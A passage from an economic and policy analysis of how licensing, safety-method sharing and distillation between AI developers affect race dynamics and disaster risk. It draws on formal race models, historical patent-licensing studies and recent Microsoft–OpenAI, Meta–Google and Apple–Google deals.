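Much of the disagreement between the models comes from their assumptions about what the follower learns. Stafford and colleagues assume that a player that catches up also understands its technology better. This is plausible if the licence includes methods, test results and access to the leader's engineers, but less so if it includes only the model weights. In that case, the follower can suddenly do much more without learning how the leader kept the model under control, and it can remove the safeguards. It may then be in the position of the gambling follower, but with a better chance of winning.

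A narrower gap is therefore most likely to lower total risk when all of these hold:

- The follower sees the leader's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster.
- It is already close enough to win by cutting corners.
- The licence brings it nearly level and includes the knowledge needed to use the technology safely.

A licence is more likely to raise total risk if the follower would otherwise have waited or given up, or if the licence leaves the leader a small margin in a race where small advantages are decisive. It may hardly affect safety if the leader keeps a comfortable margin and the follower still has no reason to gamble.

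The danger from the loser's technology also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which both sides' safety work affects the chance of disaster, for example because each runs risky tests along the way. Each side then takes less care, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If both sides' safety work counts equally and enmity is 0.9, the paper's formula implies that developers that don't know anyone's capabilities choose 45 percent less safety than when only the winner can cause a disaster. A licence that let the follower skip its most dangerous tests would be more valuable in such a race.

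Enmity is probably lower between AI companies in the same country than between hostile governments, because companies share investors and staff, and the loser can often still sell a product. Under these models, the leader's smaller lead is therefore the greater worry when companies license technology to each other, while a frustrated follower is a greater worry between governments.

### Sharing safety methods

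A leader can also share methods that make AI safer without making it more capable. Sharing them leaves the capability gap unchanged and makes it easier for trailing firms to be cautious.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be extended to this case. Suppose a developer loses k units of performance, instead of 1, for each unit of safety it adds. The follower must then give up Δ/k of safety to match the leader's score, so the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(ke). With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, a method that halves k for both developers raises the leader's safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. A licence that halved the gap but included such a method would therefore leave the risk unchanged.

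But the leader could be safer still if it kept the method to itself. Its safety level would then be 0.67, because it could be more careful without giving up as much of its advantage. This argument for secrecy applies only if the follower's technology can't cause a disaster, because otherwise the follower's caution matters too.

Safer technology can also encourage riskier use, which economists call risk compensation. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a player may avoid its most powerful technology because it is too dangerous. If that technology becomes safer, the player may start using it even though it is still much more dangerous than the alternative.

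The next table uses the values behind the paper's charts and assumes one player is a level ahead. Each time a player below the top level deploys the most powerful version it can build, the chance of disaster is 22 percent without a safety method and 16 percent with one.

| Enmity | Risk of disaster before the improvement | Risk of disaster after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 17% |

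At low enmity, both players were holding back, and the improvement makes them deploy their most powerful versions immediately. Even if the method cut the danger of each deployment to 6 percent, the overall risk would be about 6 percent, which is higher than before. At high enmity, the players were already using their most powerful versions, so making those versions safer reduces the risk. Sharing safety methods is therefore most clearly useful between the most hostile rivals, which may be the least willing to share.

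Risk compensation is weaker in Gan's model. If safety research became 25 percent more productive for every company, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements, their response cancels up to about a third of the reduction in risk. More safety knowledge still lowers the risk because Gan's companies can adjust their speed gradually, whereas Stafford and colleagues' players switch between a few distinct versions of the technology.

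Stafford and colleagues note that major powers have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability could convince them to deploy these weapons while serious dangers remain.

The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it makes the most powerful technology much safer. They could also first work on making a less powerful version safer, to give rivals a reason to choose it instead. An AI leader could apply the second idea by licensing a less capable model together with the methods for running it safely. This would help the follower most with the technology the leader would prefer it to use.

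## What happened to research after licensing in other industries

In the models, a licence for finished technology lowers the follower's research costs, which speeds it up, but also gives it income to fall back on, which slows it down. The follower speeds up overall if the first effect is larger. Nobody has measured either effect for AI developers, but economists have measured invention after licensing in chemicals, electronics and pharmaceuticals. Firms that gained access to someone else's technology usually went on to invent more, so the lower research costs seem to have mattered more than the fallback income.

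### How selection distorts the comparison

Comparing licensees with other firms can give a misleading picture of how licensing affects research, because firms choose what to license. Suppose a licence has no effect on research. If firms buy licences in areas where they already plan to expand their research by 20 percent, licensing will appear to have caused the increase. If they buy licences in areas where they plan to wind down their own research, licensing will appear to have caused the decline.

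When a government forces the leader to license its technology, the leader can't pick its licensees, which removes part of this problem. Forced licences also include deals that the firms would never have made themselves. In the simple race over finished technology, every licence that both firms would sign slowed research. Forced licences may therefore do more for innovation than voluntary ones.

### American access to German chemistry

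German firms were far ahead of American ones in synthetic organic chemistry before the First World War and received 70 percent of US patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In November 1918 the US Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed 727 of the chemical patents to 326 US firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. It granted only non-exclusive licenses and charged less than the market rate for them.

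*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compared 336 narrow categories of chemical patents in which US firms took at least one licence with about 6,900 in which they took none. After 1918, the number of patents US inventors obtained each year rose by 0.151 more per licensed category than per unlicensed category, an increase of about a quarter, although the paper's summary puts it at about 20 percent. The size of the increase is uncertain. It falls to 16 percent when the comparison includes only categories that existed before 1919, and to 8 percent when it includes only primary categories, which avoids giving extra weight to patents listed in several categories. The 8 percent estimate is not statistically significant, although the effect of each additional licence still is.

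These licensees competed directly with the leader, since German firms had returned to the US market by 1921. Their licences gave them techniques to learn from, but also products they could fall back on instead of doing research. US patenting rose in the licensed categories relative to the others, which suggests that the fallback effect did not dominate and fits Choi's argument that a licensed technology helps a firm develop the next one.

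The comparison is weaker evidence about total research, because a company that moved chemists from unlicensed categories into licensed ones would produce the same pattern without doing any more research. However, Moser and Voena point out that licences may also have helped inventors in neighbouring categories, which would make the measured effect too small.

The increase might have had another cause, such as the wartime absence of German competitors. But French inventors, who were also behind the Germans and couldn't use the US licences, didn't patent more in the licensed categories. Tariffs are harder to rule out this way because they protected only American firms. Moser and Voena therefore also looked at indigo dyes alone, where every US producer faced the same tariff and wartime shortage. Each licence there was associated with 68 percent more patents by US inventors.

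US firms could choose which confiscated patents to license, and they chose fields in which they were weak. American inventors had produced 85 percent of earlier patents across all the categories with confiscated patents, but only 50 percent in the categories where US firms took licences. Since weak firms had more catching up to do, the simple comparison probably understates the effect of licensing. To correct for this, Moser and Voena used the number of confiscated patents in a category, which US firms didn't choose, to predict the number of licences. The estimated effect of a licence rose from 0.115 to 0.306 patents a year. This method assumes that confiscated patents affected US patenting only through licensing. If German competition also weakened most where Germans had held the most patents, the higher estimate overstates the effect.

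### Learning took most of a decade

The largest effects on patent applications began around 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences. US firms had permission to use the inventions but often didn't know how. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company bought the German firm Bayer's production machinery and patents but still couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. Some patents were written to be unhelpful. The German firm BASF described the temperatures, pressures and apparatus of the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia but left out the details of the catalysts, and US firms took nearly ten years to replicate the process.

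Du Pont's own patents suggest that firms learned by using the licensed technology. Each licence that Du Pont held in a category was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents a year, compared with 0.014 for each licence held by another US firm. Moser and Voena treat this result as descriptive rather than causal, because Du Pont may have licensed technology that suited its existing research.

The age of the technology mattered too. A licence for a brand-new patent added 0.10 to 0.17 patents a year, while one for a patent with a year left to run added at most 0.01. Choi expects a leader to license only its older methods when a court can't check what it delivers. Such a licence should therefore speed up the follower much less than one for the leader's newest methods.

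### How the German leaders responded

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, studied how the same event affected German inventors, using 79,591 chemical patents from the German patent office. They compared 101 fields in which US firms had licensed German inventions with 111 fields in which they hadn't. German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each licensed field, an increase of 28 percent.

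Some of these patents may have been defensive filings of little value. German patent holders had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent in force, so Baten and colleagues did a separate count of patents that their owners kept for at least five years. In that count, the increase was 17 percent.

For the 50 German firms whose patents the Americans had licensed, the increase was 91 percent relative to other German firms. That figure is less reliable because six of the biggest firms joined the IG Farben group at the end of 1924, and the researchers had to divide the group's later patents among them according to their patenting before the war. With data only up to 1924, the increase is 35 percent.

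The German increase supports the prediction, in both Grossman and Shapiro's race model and Lin's model, that a leader works harder when its rival catches up. The increase was also strongest in fields that had had little competition, where a secure leader had the most to lose. But it began around 1924, when American patenting in the licensed fields was only starting to pick up. German firms were probably responding to the threat of competition, or to the American income they had already lost, rather than to rivals that had caught up in research.

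Selection may again make the effect look smaller than it was. US firms licensed heavily in war-related fields such as dyes, where German producers had too much capacity after the war. In azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German applications fell from about 29 to 24 a year. Heavy licensing could also have discouraged the German leaders, but fields with ten or more licensed patents had the largest increases as a group.

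Together, the two studies come closest to testing what happens when a follower gets a leader's technology, and both sides invented more. But the German firms received nothing for their patents. Under an ordinary licence, a leader that collects royalties until its next product arrives has less reason to hurry. The German firms also couldn't have planned for the confiscation, so their response isn't evidence of how firms behave when they expect to have to license. In the models, that expectation can slow a race from the start.

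### Bell's patents and firms in other markets

The Bell System, which dominated the US telephone business, settled an antitrust case in January 1956 by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. The agreement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of those in force in the United States. About 42 percent concerned telecommunications. The rest came from Bell's research in other fields, and the settlement barred Bell from entering any industry other than telecommunications.

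Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same age and technology class that had been cited equally often before 1949. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954, when Bell, to end the case, offered to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. After that, they diverged.

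| Citations to Bell patents, 1955 to 1960 | Change relative to matched patents |
|---|---|
| From all other companies and inventors | 17% more |
| From young, small companies and individual inventors | 32% more |
| From older or larger companies | 6% more, not statistically significant |
| From four large companies that already shared patents with Bell | no effect |

The last row tests whether Bell's patents were cited more simply because they covered technologies that were about to take off. If so, companies that already had access to the patents should also have cited them more.

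Almost all the extra citations came from industries where Bell didn't compete, rather than from telecommunications. The published version of the study (2020) reaches the same conclusion. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Under the effort rule, rivals had no reason to speed up, because the licence made research cheaper but the reward for success stayed close to zero.

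The American chemical firms gained as direct rivals because they had customers. The Bell case is consistent with that result but adds the condition that the follower must be able to sell what it invents. It also gives little support to the idea that having licensed technology to fall back on discourages research, since a telephone equipment maker that couldn't sell its own products couldn't sell licensed ones either.

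Citations are a poor way to detect Gallini's effect, because a firm that gave up its search for an alternative and built on Bell's technology instead would cite Bell more, even if it did less research. Watzinger and colleagues tested whether companies had merely replaced citations to other technologies with citations to Bell and concluded that this didn't explain the increase.

They also counted all new patents, including those that didn't cite Bell. In the first few years, other companies' patenting rose about 25 percent in technology categories that contained a Bell patent, relative to similar categories that didn't, with only a small rise in telecommunications. The gap kept widening after the licensed patents expired. But it began to open in 1953, a year before Bell's proposal, so the settlement may not explain all of it.

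Unlike the German firms, Bell didn't speed up its research. It built slightly less on its own patents, and its total patenting grew a little more slowly than at comparable companies. Its research spending stayed at about 0.5 percent of revenue and shifted towards telecommunications, the only business still open to it. Bell had little reason to change pace, because no rival was catching up in its home market and regulators set its rate of return.

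### Firms that chose to license

*Competition, Technology Licensing-in, and Innovation* (Moreira, Klueter and Tasselli, 2020) followed 206 pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms from 1989 to 2004. The study recorded when rivals launched drugs in a disease area where a firm was doing research, how many technology licences the firm then bought, and how many patents it later obtained in that area.

Moreira and colleagues found that firms bought more licences when rivals launched products, and that those that bought more went on to patent more in the areas under threat. A rival's launch could easily cause both, by prompting a firm to license more and do more research at the same time. The study therefore used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the licences from the firm's decision to buy them. The method is reliable only if whatever predicts licensing doesn't also affect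 research directly. The sample also leaves out firms that never bought a licence, so the study can't compare licensees with firms that rely entirely on their own work.

The effect was stronger in firms that had already invested heavily in research in the threatened area. Moreira and colleagues suggest that these firms could combine the new technology with more of their own, and that they had more to lose by abandoning the field. In the model with a fallback, these would be the firms whose research costs fall the most. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Doraszelski's model, in which a firm with more knowledge can spend less on research, because patents measure research output, not spending.

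A capable follower is therefore likely to gain more from a licence than one that is far behind, which is also why Choi expects leaders to withhold their best methods from capable followers. But the licensor in this study need not be the rival that launched the drug. In one example, the drug company Gilead licensed an antibody platform from Trianni, a specialist supplier. So the study is better evidence of how followers use outside technology to respond to a leader than of what happens when the leader helps them.

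Licensees also seem to invent faster. According to Moreira and colleagues, a 2012 study by Leone and Reichstein found that licensing shortens the time a firm takes to produce an invention. The licensee starts from a working solution and can learn things the licensor hasn't published. The race models are about speed, so this finding supports their prediction for know-how more directly than patent counts do. By the effort rule, the gain should be smaller under a grant-back clause that takes away part of the licensee's reward. The selection problem applies here too, since a firm in a hurry has more reason to buy a ready-made solution.

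### Patents compared with secret methods

A patent licence removes a legal barrier, and some of the measured gains come from that alone. Anyone could already read Bell's patents before 1956. The extra citations disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample and the matched patents of the same age expired and became free for everyone to use. AI developers rely mainly on secrecy and rarely face this legal barrier, so the part of Bell's 17 percent gain that came from permission has little counterpart in AI.

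Access to the leader's know-how does have a counterpart in AI. Watzinger and colleagues found smaller effects among foreign companies, which could use Bell's patents for free but received no technical assistance. The American chemists lost years because they had permission but lacked know-how. An AI leader that sent its code and engineers would supply that know-how, so the follower could speed up much sooner. A follower that received only model weights could use them immediately, unlike Winthrop with Bayer's machines, but might still need a long time to learn how to build the next model.

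Patent counts are also a better measure of research in chemicals than in AI. Baten and colleagues chose chemicals partly because patents protect chemical inventions unusually well, so firms have good reason to file them. A licence for secret AI methods could greatly increase a follower's research without leading to any patents.

Patenting also lets the leader learn from followers' improvements. When American firms patented their improvements, German firms could read at least part of what the Americans had done. An AI follower could keep its improvements secret, and the leader would then learn little from them unless the licence required sharing.

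## Licences and access deals between AI companies

AI companies have made deals that cover finished models and, in at least one case, secret research methods. There are too few deals to compare statistically, and companies publish only some of the terms. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is the most informative because the restrictions on Microsoft changed while its access to OpenAI's models continued.

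### Microsoft's original bargain

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, took an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model in 2020, and invested another $10 billion in 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to GeekWire, he said Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. In the licensing models, by contrast, a licence never takes resources from the follower's laboratory.

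The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by itself and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told them that "for a company of our scale, that's a big limitation". The ban was due to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

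OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access if its board decided that it had achieved AGI. A 2023 amendment let OpenAI end Microsoft's exclusive rights even earlier, once the board judged that OpenAI's AI could earn the maximum profits owed to investors. Microsoft alone was owed up to $92 billion. Microsoft could therefore lose its fallback just when the technology became most valuable.

Microsoft also didn't receive all the know-how it expected. Suleyman reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its obligations. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's selective sharing made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as chain of thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps. These reports give only one side of a dispute, but they fit Choi's prediction that a leader will hold back its best methods from a capable follower when a contract can't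 specify exactly what to deliver.

Microsoft built its own models even under these limits. After OpenAI's Arrakis, a model meant to reduce Microsoft's running costs, failed, Microsoft developed a family of small, cheap models called Phi. In March 2024 it hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his company, Inflection, and paid $650 million for rights to Inflection's technology. Microsoft was soon training a much larger model, MAI-1, with about 500 billion parameters, as The Information reported in *Meet MAI-1*. OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters.

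In August 2025 Microsoft released the model MAI-1-preview. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI used more than 100,000 for its Grok model (Albergotti, *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, 2025). At the time, MAI-1-preview ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a public site for comparing models (TechSpot, *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI*, 2025).

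### The new terms

By mid-2025 Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights beyond 2030. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business and needed Microsoft's approval to do so. This gave Microsoft, the trailing firm, a bargaining advantage unrelated to its research.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) summarised in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. They amended it again on 27 April 2026.

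| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive rights, which OpenAI could end by declaring AGI | Rights through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive rights through 2032 |
| Research methods | Some access, in dispute | Rights until 2030 or until experts verify AGI, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| Microsoft's own AGI research | Barred | Allowed, with compute limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | No change announced |

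Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research end sooner than its rights to OpenAI's models and products. The rights to models and products include models that OpenAI builds after achieving AGI. The agreement defines research as the confidential methods used to develop models, and it includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use. Weights, model architecture and the code for adapting a model don't count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those for longer.

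The compute limits apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI. They were well above the compute used to train leading models in October 2025, so they probably didn't restrict Microsoft at first. But if training runs keep growing, Microsoft will eventually have to choose between using OpenAI's technology and training the largest models it can. This gives it a reason to develop its own methods early.

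Under the April amendment, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap. HotHardware reports that the percentage is 20% and the cap is $38 billion.

These changes affect Microsoft's fallback in opposite directions. Microsoft keeps more of what it earns from products that use OpenAI's models, but other cloud companies can now compete for the same customers. We can't tell which effect is larger without the revenue figures.

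### What Microsoft built afterwards

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025. In Decoder's June 2026 interview *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman said that since October 2025 he had been hiring researchers and building computing clusters large enough to train frontier models.

That month Microsoft announced seven models, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. The model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). In blind comparisons on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's *Microsoft tops Google in image generation while playing catch up on reasoning* (2026) put MAI-Thinking-1 roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model. It was a large improvement on MAI-1-preview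 but still short of the frontier.

Microsoft then began to use its own models instead of its partners' in some product features, where they were cheaper or where customers needed to control the location of their data. OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). Microsoft's security system MDASH ran a small Microsoft model but sent difficult tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models (Kobsik, 2026, *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*). In cases like this, the follower's own model complements the licensed one, so the licence still has some value even if the follower's model succeeds.

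In October 2026 Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had trained a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, using a quarter as much computing. (A base model is the result of the first, most general stage of training.) He said the comparison relied on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July and moved on to its GPT-6 models by November, so Microsoft was still behind, though perhaps only by months.

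Microsoft has access to its partner OpenAI's models but still builds competing ones, and it released seven more in November. Its MAI Code 2 reached 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

### Did lifting the restriction cause the growth?

Restrictions in a licence could greatly affect the follower's speed. In the earlier model of a follower with a fallback, suppose again that a licence gives the follower a fallback of 3 and know-how that halves its research costs. If the contract allows only small AI models, worth 4, the follower's speed is 0.73. If the contract also allows a model worth 8, the speed is 2.32, about three times as high, with the same fallback and know-how.

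With no licence and no restriction, the follower's speed would be 2.00. Someone who saw only that the follower slowed to 0.73 after signing might blame the fallback, when in this example the restriction is responsible. The numbers are only illustrative, but people could make the same mistake about Microsoft's quiet years before 2025.

The timing doesn't prove that the new contract caused the growth. Microsoft was already training MAI-1 in 2024, and Suleyman says that in early 2025, months before the limits ended, the company decided to build frontier models, and that this decision shaped the contract negotiations. Microsoft's ambition may have caused both the change in the contract and the growth in research that followed. But Microsoft would have had little reason to negotiate an end to the old limits if they hadn't constrained its work.

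Another explanation is that Microsoft feared depending on OpenAI. Suleyman links the change in strategy partly to November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, although he says the concern began earlier. GeekWire reports that Nadella warned in an April 2022 email that OpenAI might outgrow Microsoft, much as Microsoft had outgrown its partner IBM. In the fallback model, a follower works harder if it could lose its licensed income at any time. The October agreement made that income more secure, which should have slowed Microsoft down, so insecurity alone doesn't easily explain why its effort grew afterwards. Microsoft may have been planning for 2032, when its rights still end, because a competitive research organisation takes years to build.

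The licence itself may have helped Microsoft progress. Suleyman said in April 2026 that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft could use preview versions of the best models to develop its own. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, considers this partly an excuse for not leading but agrees that early access gives Microsoft's researchers a shortcut. Some of Microsoft's progress could therefore come from easier research rather than greater effort.

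The whole industry was also spending more. By August 2025, Meta, which had no comparable ban on its own AGI research, had raised its forecast for that year's capital spending to between $66 billion and $72 billion. If the next lead in AI was becoming more valuable to everyone, Microsoft would probably have expanded its research even under the old contract, as far as the limits allowed.

Product launches are also an imperfect measure of effort. A company contractually barred from AGI research has reason to keep quiet about ambitious projects, so some of the apparent growth in effort may be work that Microsoft was already doing but had not disclosed.

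Microsoft's stake in OpenAI should have somewhat reduced its incentive to compete with the company. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October restructuring, so each dollar of profit it took from OpenAI would reduce its own share of OpenAI's profit by about 27 cents. Microsoft's research grew despite this.

The restriction is the most likely reason Microsoft's work stayed relatively small before October 2025, since Suleyman complained about it and Microsoft negotiated to remove it. It is much harder to tell how much of the later growth would have happened without the new contract.

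### Meta as a customer of Google

Meta bought only usage access from Google, which was less access than Microsoft had. In August 2025 Meta's executives were considering using Google's and OpenAI's models in its apps until its own Llama 5 was ready, according to a report by The Information that The Tech Portal summarised. Meta's engineers already used Anthropic's models for coding.

Meta later used Google's Gemini for customer service, advertisers' chatbots, coding, detecting scams and removing harmful content. It chose Gemini because it worked better than Meta's own models, according to a Financial Times report described in Thubron's *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI for customer service*. Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the capacity Meta wanted. The shortage disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, and Meta told its staff to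 use AI more sparingly.

Scarce capacity explains Google's limits on Meta better than a wish to slow down a trailing competitor does. Google also limited other customers, though less severely, and Meta stood out because it wanted so much capacity. Demand for Google's models was growing quickly. They were processing more than 16 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a minute through direct access, up 60 percent in a quarter.

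This doesn't completely rule out rivalry. When capacity is short, a supplier has to choose whose orders to cut, and it may cut a competitor's before an ordinary customer's. Testing for this would require knowing whether Google cut Meta's supply by more than that of other customers with equally large orders.

Google's later conduct is some evidence that it was not generally trying to hold Meta back. Business Today reported that in November 2026 Google began offering three of Meta's new Muse models to its cloud customers, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly welcomed them. Google can earn money from hosting these models even when they compete with Gemini.

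The published accounts of the Gemini deal mention no promise by Meta to limit its research, and Meta kept developing its own models while using Gemini. In July 2026, Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 aggressively and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised other developers' high margins, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI compete for more cost-efficient AI models* (2026). Meta used Gemini as a temporary fallback, and in the fallback model such an arrangement does little to slow a follower's research.

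The capacity limits may have strengthened Meta's reasons to build its own models, but they can't explain why it started. Meta formed its Superintelligence Labs and hired new leaders for it in 2025, well before Google's warning. The limits could have delayed Meta's research in the short run, because the company had been using Gemini for coding.

Usage access also has a cost for the leader that economic models of licensing usually omit. A patent holder can license another company without using anything up, whereas a model provider needs computing power to serve each customer. Suppose a request earns Google 3 from Meta, but the same computing power would earn 4 from another customer. Google loses 1 by serving Meta, even if Meta poses no competitive threat. The leader avoids this cost if the follower runs licensed weights on its own machines.

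### Apple builds on Gemini

In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to base the next generation of Apple Foundation Models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. These models power Apple's AI features, including its assistant, Siri. Apple said it had evaluated the alternatives and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. Its AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud system.

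The statement mentions no restriction on Apple's research. The deal makes Apple's later releases hard to interpret, because a better Apple model could reflect Apple's own work, a better version of Gemini, or both. Counting Apple's new models would therefore overstate how much independent research it does.

Jiang and Shi's model of a licensed component fits Apple's deal with Google better than Gallini's model, in which a firm licenses its technology to a rival so that the rival stops searching for its own. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and a better AI model can make them more valuable even if Google supplies the hardest part. Apple may then do less research on general models and work harder on the features that use them. Microsoft, by contrast, sells AI models directly to other companies and has more to gain from a frontier model of its own.

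### Distillation without permission

A follower can also distil a leader's model without permission. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid this, but the terms are hard to enforce, as Henderson and Lemley argue.

The practice isn't confined to companies that are far behind or abroad. At the 2026 trial, a lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok. Musk said this was general practice in the industry and, when asked whether that meant yes, answered "partly", according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. His answer doesn't show how much xAI gained from using OpenAI's models or how much of Grok's ability came from other research.

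On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

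Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself; a developer may, for example, distil its own large model into a smaller one. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Better protection of American models should widen the gap again if the official is right, but the gap might hardly change if Chinese companies' own research matters more. A short gap is consistent with both accounts, so it doesn't show which is correct.

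Distillation only partly replaces a licence. The follower can train only on outputs it can obtain, so it can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself. It also doesn't receive the leader's code, failed experiments or training methods. Microsoft AI argues that an imitator remains tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations, and says that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling any other company's model. Microsoft was promoting its own product, but its choice shows that a follower with extensive access may still prefer to learn how to build models independently.

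### How copying weakens the leader's position

A follower that can copy a technology has an alternative to paying for a licence. In the earlier example, a firm earns 10 if it alone has the technology and each firm earns 6 if both have it, so the licence fee lies between 4 and 6.

If the follower can distil the technology instead, it earns 4 after costs, because its copy is slightly worse. Competition from the copy reduces the leader's earnings to 7. The follower will now pay no more than 2 for a licence, and the leader will accept as little as 1, because it can no longer keep the market to itself.

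| | Follower can't copy | Follower can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's earnings without a licence | 10 | 7 |
| Follower's earnings without a licence | 0 | 4 |
| Range of possible fees | 4 to 6 | 1 to 2 |
| Leader's earnings with a licence, including the fee | 10 to 12 | 7 to 8 |

Copying can lead to licences that would otherwise be unprofitable. If competition is so intense that each firm earns only 4 when both have the technology, the leader normally refuses to license it. But if the follower can distil a copy that earns it 2.5 and reduces the leader's earnings to 5, the two together earn 7.5 without a licence and 8 with one. Both are then better off with a licence if the fee is between 1 and 1.5. A leader's willingness to license may therefore suggest that it expects rivals to copy its technology anyway.

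The prospect of a low fee also slows the race to develop the technology. In the earlier example of two level firms, each works at a speed of 3.67 if it expects the winner to license the technology for a fee of 5. Each firm's speed falls to 1.76 if both expect a fee of only 1.5 because the loser could distil the technology instead. This assumes that the loser can copy at once. AI followers need time to obtain outputs and train on them, so the winner can earn more before a copy arrives, and the slowdown should be smaller.

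A firm can protect its lead by watching for suspicious accounts, limiting what a model reveals about its reasoning, or delaying the sale of its best models. But these measures can reduce its income, because honest customers may find a restricted model less useful, and the firm earns nothing from a model until it sells it.

A leading firm's bargaining position remains stronger for things that rivals can't get from its models' outputs. Microsoft negotiated for rights to OpenAI's confidential methods as well as its models, and Meta couldn't replace the computing capacity it wanted from Google by copying Gemini's answers. Leading firms may therefore find it easier to charge for know-how, early access and reliable supply than for the abilities of a model already on sale.

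Distillation also makes it harder to reward a follower for restraint. In a technology-sharing bargain, the leader's main threat is to stop sharing if the follower joins the race. A follower that can distil each new model loses less if the leader stops sharing, so it has less reason to stay out of the race.
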